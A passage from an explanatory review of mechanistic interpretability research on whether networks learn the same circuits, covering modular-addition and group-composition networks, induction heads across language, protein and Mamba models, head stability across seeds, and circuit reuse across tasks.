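where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs on many moduli, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

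This description fits every design McCracken and colleagues tried, with up to four layers. It does so by leaving out how a network gets from two separate angles to their sum, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ. They acknowledge this and compare it to calling two programs the same algorithm even though their machine code differs. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong would require knowing the omitted step.

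### Strong and weak universality

Addition modulo $p$ is one example of group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group in which order matters, because doing shuffle $a$ then $b$ usually gives a different result from doing $b$ then $a$.

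*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the rotation algorithm to all finite groups. A representation $\rho$, in the mathematical sense rather than the sense of a network's activations, assigns a matrix to each operation in a group, so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The group of five-card shuffles has six irreducible representations apart from the trivial one, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

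In the proposed algorithm, a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. For one of the size-4 representations, called the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4 because it agrees on all five cards, while the closest wrong answers have two cards swapped and score 2.

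Chughtai and colleagues used these networks to separate two claims:

- **Strong universality:** all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits.
- **Weak universality:** the same principles underlie all the models, but each one implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found signs of their algorithm in all of them. But when they trained 50 MLPs on the five-card shuffles, changing only the seed, the networks didn't all use the same representations. Most used two, typically the standard representation and the size-1 representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Some used more, and none used the size-6 representation. The networks also learned their representations in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took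 this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

### A dispute over the same networks

The claim of weak universality depends on Chughtai and colleagues having identified the algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the earlier set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks looked up matrices or multiplied them, except in the case of the even-or-odd representation.

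The trained network contained neurons that each test one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place $j$, and the second moves the card in place $k$ to place 5. The combined shuffle passes the test only if $j = k$. A neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtract the value for $k$ from the value for $j$. When the places match, the result is 0. For $j = 2$ and $k = 4$, it is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron fires, which indicates a mismatch. For $j = 4$ and $k = 2$, it is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect this mismatch. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, identify the shuffle completely. The shuffles that pass a given test form a coset.

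If each candidate $c$ gets a point for every test on which it agrees with $ab$, its score increases with the number of cards that $c$ and $ab$ put in the same place. The trace for the standard representation measures the same thing, so two different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of logits. Much of the original evidence therefore couldn't distinguish them.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering 128 networks. Their account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then detect both kinds of mismatch. The networks did become more confident in the right answers, which the matrix account does not predict. Swapping the first shuffle's embeddings with the second's cut accuracy to 1%.

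### Proofs as a test of the explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two accounts and set a harder test. They turned each explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. An explanation passes if the program runs faster than trying every input and the guaranteed accuracy is still high.

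Their own explanation relies on small sets of vectors that a representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices rearrange as the shuffles rearrange five cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set. Such a neuron involves a single irreducible representation and takes constant values on cosets, which accounts for both earlier observations.

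It also explains why networks learn one representation of the five-card shuffles much more often than another whose matrices are also 4 × 4, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common representation needs fewer neurons. Its smallest suitable set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit takes $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the rare one needs 10 vectors and therefore $10^2 = 100$ neurons.

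Across 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For most of the rest, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks lacked some of the pairs or combined them inconsistently. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks.

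A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have been too conservative. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, and the results went in the same direction. This casts doubt on using ablations to show that two networks share a circuit. The unification is the best account so far of the networks it fits, but it doesn't yet explain what all 100 networks have in common.

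### What the random start decides

Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons tied to single irreducible representations, including the networks they couldn't explain. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that built the sparse autoencoders) give a mathematical reason to expect this. They prove that in a simplified two-layer network trained on any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation. For commutative groups, every non-trivial representation is equally likely, and each neuron settles on the one that is strongest in its random starting weights. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every possible input. It also uses a loss that approximates the real one only for a limited time.

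The same features appear in networks well outside these assumptions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

The effect of the random seed on a whole network depends on the network's design. He et al. trained a network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, and each frequency got a nearly equal share of the neurons, so two such networks would differ mainly in which neuron handled which frequency. McCracken et al. likewise found that MLPs with one hidden layer learn every frequency if their embeddings are fixed. MLPs with trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer learned only a handful, and McCracken et al. couldn't explain why. If two networks each picked five of the 56 frequencies modulo 113 at random,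 they would share only 0.45 of a frequency on average, so strong universality fails badly by that measure.

This failure adds very little work for a researcher, though. When $p$ is prime, a circuit for frequency 14 is a circuit for frequency 1 with the numbers relabelled, much as one curve detector in InceptionV1 is a rotated copy of another. The Fourier transform, a standard calculation, shows which frequencies a network has. Differences between the representations of card shuffles are more substantial, because relabelling cannot turn a circuit of 25 neurons into one of 100.

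Modular addition may also make what networks learn look more arbitrary than it usually is. When $p$ is prime, every frequency works equally well, so which ones a network learns depends only on chance. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that if the input encoding favours some representations over others, two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn them one at a time, in an order that the encoding determines. Real data rarely makes all the options equally good, as arithmetic modulo a prime does, so seeds might matter less there.

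The networks are most alike in the kind of features they use. In most of the networks that researchers have explained, neurons respond to frequencies or their equivalents in other groups, and the neurons' contributions add up at the right answer. Different networks often use different features of this kind. Researchers still dispute whether neurons combine the two inputs in the same way across networks, even when the networks have one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task completely. This combining step is the part that most resembles a circuit, and researchers needed several attempts to describe it even in half of one set of networks.

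## Whether the same attention heads form in separately trained language models

Language models do many different tasks, and nobody has a formula for the next word, so researchers can't compare whole models as they did with networks trained on modular addition. They have mostly looked instead for particular attention heads that recur across models. The best documented is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the same text.

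### How an induction head works

An attention head finds out where to draw information from by comparing vectors. It computes a query $q$ from the residual stream at the current position, and a key $k_j$ from the stream at each position $j$ up to the current one. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's score. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (leaving out a scaling constant):

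$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

Take the text "blue fox ran past blue", with one token per word. A model with an induction head predicts "fox" like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position into the next. At position 2, where the token is "fox", it adds a signal that the token before was "blue".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "blue". It computes its keys from the signals that the previous-token head added, so the key at position 2 stands for "blue", the key at position 3 for "fox", and so on.
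3. The query matches the key at position 2. If that score is 4 and the other four are 0, position 2 gets a weight of 54.6/58.6, or 93%.
4. The induction head copies "fox" from position 2 in a form that raises the logit of "fox".

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because, without the first step, the key at position 2 would encode only "fox", and the query for "blue" would not match it.

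### Thirty-four models, trained once each

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in tiny models that had attention heads but no MLP blocks. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for them in 34 models, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They couldn't trace the circuit through the weights of the larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit.

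Induction heads formed in every model with at least two layers. They appeared abruptly. In the larger models this happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which was 1% or 2% of the total for the largest. In the same short period the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, so a model then typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

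Two things could happen together without one causing the other, so the team altered the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $s$, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads also removed almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The team had no ablations for its large models, so the evidence there is mainly that the two changes happen at the same time.

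This is strong evidence that induction heads form across a wide range of sizes. It is weaker evidence about random seeds, because Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. (Small models trained only on books went through the same change.)

Defining a head by its behaviour can also group different circuits together. In GPT-2, the team saw signs of a second way to do induction. In this version, an early head at position 5 of the example attends to the earlier "blue" and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 2. Both kinds of induction head attend to "fox" and copy it, but they depend on earlier heads that do different things.

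In the 13-billion-weight model, some induction heads also did more than repeat text, so the name "induction head" describes only part of what they do. When a sentence was followed by its translation, one head attended to the matching word in the original. When the text was a list of lines such as "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on the types of word, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

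### What the heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode which task the prompt demonstrates.

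To find function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts, each with ten examples of the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer.

Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector behaviour, and seven of the 12 models had none. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating induction heads can easily remove some function-vector behaviour too. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with over a billion weights did about as well on new examples of a task as they did with random heads ablated. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing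 the induction heads still reduced performance a lot.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different abilities that are both called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. The other study measured how well a model learns a task from ten examples, which seems to rely on different heads.

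Yin and Steinhardt regard their results as a challenge to strong versions of universality, because the importance of the heads changed with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, while in the larger models function-vector heads mattered far more. Induction heads did recur, so someone who had studied them in the smallest model would have recognised them in the largest, but would probably have misjudged how much they contributed to learning from examples.

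A head's role can also change during training. In seven models from Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt guess that learning induction first helps models develop the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, which would lower their induction scores, but this explanation fits less well with the damage they saw after ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores.

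### Proteins and Mamba

If induction is a natural solution to repetition, it should also appear in models that were not trained on text. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, found it in ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers trained on proteins. These models use amino acids as tokens and are trained to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a sequence instead of predicting the next one. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. Both models filled in a hidden amino acid correctly at least 99% of the time when the two copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when up to half the positions differed.

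In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads were consistently part of the circuit for imperfect repeats. Of these, 99 attended to positions a fixed distance away, as a previous-token head does, and 43 attended to particular amino acids. The other seven were induction heads, which were the first to raise the score of the right answer. Many important neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which presumably helps the model line up two copies that no longer match exactly.

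This is good evidence that induction doesn't depend on language or on next-token prediction. Two of the three kinds of head, which make up 106 of the 149 heads, were already familiar from language models. But a researcher who knew only about language models would have had to work out the other 43 heads and the biochemical neurons from scratch. Of the two protein models, only ESM-3 had neurons for amino acids that disrupt helices, perhaps because it had also trained on protein structures and ESM-C hadn't.

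Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention heads. It processes tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary of them, called its state. Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a small Mamba with Pythia-160M, trained on the same dataset. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature most correlated with it. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythias with different seeds and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single token, which any model processing the same tokens would probably have.

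Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba with much the same structure as a transformer's, but Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late. In the example, the convolution would carry "blue" forward to the position of "fox", so the two enter the state together. The previous-token head in a transformer has roughly the same effect.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) likewise attributes Mamba's induction to the short convolutions. Without them, Mamba could still learn a more transformer-like form of induction on a related task, so a single architecture can learn induction in more than one way. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) suggests that less carries over between architectures. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer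 circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5% of features transferable. Both sets of results could be right, since the features in Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary also had different effects in different models.

### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

By now "the same circuit" has meant the same behaviour, the same partners, and roughly the same steps in a network with no heads at all. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. The last column applies them to a pair of induction heads:

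| Axis | What the parts have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both continue repeated random sequences |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are in the model | Both are a third of the way up |
| Relational | How they interact with other parts | Both read from a previous-token head |
| Configurational | Their region of weight or activation space | Both have weights of a similar form |

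Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for two circuits to be doing the same thing. Similarity on the other axes adds confidence and helps researchers predict what they will find in a model nobody has examined. Trott thinks induction heads do well on the first four axes, though GPT-2's alternative mechanism is an exception on the relational axis.

Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds each. Each head's score was the average share of attention that a token gave to the token just before it, measured on ten English stories at 16 points in training. In nearly every model, the best head's score began to rise sharply around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in these scores. The rise came slightly earlier and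 went further in larger models.

The heads' locations were less predictable than their timing. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and their locations varied even more between model sizes. So a researcher who had studied one Pythia model could predict when a previous-token head would form in another, but only roughly where.

The agreement in timing is probably real, but the statistics make it look stronger than it is. The scores all start low, rise and level off, and any two curves of that shape correlate highly if they rise at about the same time. All the models were also trained on the same data in much the same way. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads, so the number of training tokens needed in one set-up may not apply to another. As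 Trott acknowledges, the experiment measured where heads attended but did not test what they contributed to predictions.

That gap matters more for more complex heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word is intended, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They found candidates in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M that attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it, and whose attention grew as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. But an ordinary previous-token head would also attend to the right word in these phrases. When Rivière and Trott put "kind of" between the two words, or used a verb as the clue, the candidates in the smaller model often failed to attend to the clue, while several in the larger model still did. The heads in both models would have seemed to do the same job if they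 had been tested only on the original sentences.

### Different heads, same steps

Heads can also swap roles within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They studied one circuit in detail, the one that completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". At the end of training it had three steps:

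1. Induction heads, and heads that detect duplicate tokens, register that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated one.

In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing series such as "Monday, Tuesday" also lost its role, just as a head six layers higher took it over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

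To check whether the steps themselves had changed, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much of each step depended on the expected heads. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly steady through training and was also high in the larger models. This looks like weak universality, in which different components implement the same principles. But at a ratio of 50%, half of a step's effect comes from other components, which could differ from model to model.

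Even closely related models differed. The circuit in Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, while those in other Pythia sizes did. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's logit, but in GPT-2, where researchers first described the circuit, they lowered the right one. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, so a researcher who already knew the three steps would still have more heads to identify in a bigger model.

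Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied only one family of models, Pythia, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same data, so the results are better evidence that a circuit recurs across model sizes than across developers.

### One design, fifty seeds

The studies so far looked only for known kinds of head, so they couldn't measure how many heads have no counterpart in another model. Bali and colleagues compared every head instead. They trained 26 configurations of small transformer, which differed in depth, number of heads, whether they had MLP blocks, and whether training used weight decay. They used 50 seeds for each of 24 configurations and five seeds for each of the other two, which were versions of GPT-2 small with 12 layers and 124 million weights. This produced 1,210 models.

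They described each head by its attention table for a prompt, which lists how much attention every token gives to each token up to and including itself. They compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their tables, averaged over 100 prompts. For each head $i$ in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another model, and then averaged over all the other models:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_j \left[ \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_i(p),\, A_j^{(n)}(p)\right) \right]$$

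Here $N$ is the number of seeds, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A_j^{(n)}(p)$ is the table of head $j$ in model $n$ for prompt $p$. A head scores 1 if every other model has a head in that layer with the same attention pattern.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, trained without weight decay, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. Most of the deeper models scored lowest near the middle, and the dip was larger in models with more layers. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly, so most of the low-scoring heads hadn't simply formed in a different layer.

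The score has no baseline for chance, which makes 0.70 hard to interpret. Take a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token. On a prompt of three tokens, their tables are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

They agree only in the first row, where the first token can attend only to itself, yet their similarity is 1/3. With $n$ tokens it would be $1/n$, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from five tokens to fifty. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in long prompts, but some of the fall could occur because this forced agreement adds less to the score as prompts get longer.

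The dip may also partly reflect how much the heads within a layer differ. Heads in the early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle were more distinctive. When all the heads in a layer are alike, almost any of them will match about equally well. A fairer score would subtract the similarity expected from an arbitrary head at the same depth, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline when they matched neurons. The middle layers might still be the least stable, but by a smaller margin.

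Bali and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the deeper layers, removing heads with low stability scores tended to hurt predictions more than removing others in the same layer. If that holds up, explanations of the most important heads in those layers are the least likely to transfer. But the evidence is thin, because the correlations were small and noisy, and each came from the 8 to 16 heads of a single layer in one model. With eight heads, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation below about 0.7.

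Weight decay had a clearer effect. It raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, with almost no change in how well they predicted text, possibly because it limits the growth of the weights. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.96 to almost zero. Developers normally train large language models with weight decay, so the figure of 0.70 may be too pessimistic for them. But the dip grew with depth, and large models have many more than 12 layers.

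The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues suggest this helps explain how models with different heads can produce similar outputs. But they measured the stream with CKA, which isn't on the same scale as the score for heads and can be inflated when there are few inputs.

Attention tables are also an imperfect guide to what heads do, because they show where a head reads from but not what it writes. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads in their larger models that attended to the same tokens as induction heads but *lowered* those tokens' logits. Bali and colleagues' measure could rate such a head a perfect match for an induction head. The measure can also miss real matches, for example if two heads in one model together do what a single head does in another.

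Induction heads could have formed in every one of the 1,210 models that has room for them, despite the low average for the middle layers, because they may be only a few heads among many. The prompts were ordinary prose, dialogue, lists and bits of code, most of which would give an induction head little to repeat. Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their models, so anyone could run the test with repeated random tokens on each of the 50 seeds and find out how often induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models, fail to form.

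## Whether one language model reuses its components across tasks

Even if attention heads vary between training runs, explaining a single model could take much less work if it used the same components for many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the worst case, in which a model handles every task differently and a full set of its circuits is no easier to understand than the model itself. The paper's evidence against this starts with the circuit that completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

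### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported this circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The paper calls the task indirect object identification, because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the sentence. The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits of the two names, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with unrelated names, and let the change reach only the later parts they were studying.

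The search found 26 heads in seven groups. In the main steps, which Tigges and colleagues later tracked through training in Pythia, inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated "John". Induction heads also take part, but they pass on the position of the first "John" instead of playing their usual role of predicting what comes next.

The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by about 3.10 with only the circuit intact, compared with 3.56 in the full model, so the circuit recovered 87% of the difference. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst sets they found produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's original logit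 difference.

The circuit did help predict when the model would make errors. If the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on ordinary prompts. An extra sentence about John didn't have this effect.

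### A second task for the same heads

Merullo and colleagues first found much the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They then gave the model a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. A solved example earlier in the prompt shows the model what to do.

The indirect object and Colored Objects tasks both require the model to notice a repeated word and use it to choose which item to copy. The repeated word is a name to ignore in the first task and an object to look up in the second. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. The indirect object circuit also has three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The Colored Objects circuit has three heads that gather information from the question.

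Two random sets of that size would have only about two heads in common. That is a weak comparison, though, because some heads may matter for almost everything the model does. Merullo and colleagues also mention a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a range of years with a later year. They say it shares essentially no heads with that model's indirect object circuit, which is some evidence that circuits in the same model don't automatically overlap.

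They then tried to repair the second circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the negative mover was mostly inactive. The researchers forced these four heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

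This intervention requires knowing the right answer in order to point the heads at the wrong ones, so it isn't a way to improve the model. Part of the gain is unsurprising. The negative mover lowers the logit of any word it attends to, so aiming it at wrong answers should help whatever the rest of the circuit does. Redirecting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through other heads. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the logits roughly tripled, as expected from the indirect object circuit. This is good evidence that one link in the circuit, from inhibition heads to mover heads, works the same way on names and on colours.

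In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez also report a sub-circuit that serves several tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B. Their tasks are continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months, which are even more alike than the tasks with names and colours. Neither study shows how much two circuits overlap when the tasks have little in common.

### Circuits for six tasks

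Li and Subramani object that tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm, because every task may need that component. In five models, they compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by importance and kept the top tenth. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these individual circuits. They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is the share of an average example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. *Specificity* compares the damage to task $A$ from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks:

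$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, when researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. If accuracy on addition drops 60 points when they ablate the addition circuit and an average of 58 points when they ablate another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points, and the "addition circuit" is hardly specific to addition.

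They ranked the model's parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a part's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that part. The two methods differ in how they estimate this dependence.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
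| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but ablating a different task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific to their tasks, but the neurons involved are largely different for each example. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

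The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing an addition circuit from one paper with a logic circuit from another would therefore reveal little about whether the tasks share parts if the papers used different methods.

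Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the parts in the circuits EAP-IG found were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a circuit with a tenth of the model's parts would contain at least 21 of the 26 blocks. Any two such circuits must share at least 16 blocks, whatever the tasks, and ablating either circuit would probably ruin the model's performance on almost any task. At this scale, the method has little chance of finding a circuit specific to one task.

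In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These shared components look general-purpose. Merullo and colleagues searched only attention heads, so these findings don't refute their claim about inhibition and mover heads. But they do show that 78% overlap couldn't have established the claim without the repair experiment.

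Addition was an exception to the general pattern. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. The indirect object task was an exception among neuron circuits, because ablating its neurons did not change its accuracy. This makes sense if attention heads perform most of the computation for that task, as they seem to in GPT-2.

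Other work from 2026 also suggests that models use some shared and some separate parts across tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for a given task under two styles of prompt, but unrelated tasks often used different heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares six instruction-following tasks and finds a common division of labour in which neurons store and carry out instructions and heads route them. But the neurons it identified for one task usually helped that task most.

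*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies attention heads that make a model favour words already in its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a component that also worked on other families of relations. Counting identical heads could understate reuse in such cases.

### Several mechanisms within one task

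All of these comparisons assume that a model uses one circuit for each task, although it may solve different examples of a task in different ways. Rai and colleagues showed that a search on a mixture of sums and questions about boxes can merge two circuits into one that is faithful to both tasks. Of the merged circuit's connections, 28% were in both of the circuits they had found for the tasks separately, 15% were only in the one for sums, 55% were only in the one for boxes, and 2% were in neither.

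They then asked whether ordinary tasks are mixtures too. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for one variant and tested it on another, repeating this in up to three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test data.

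| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
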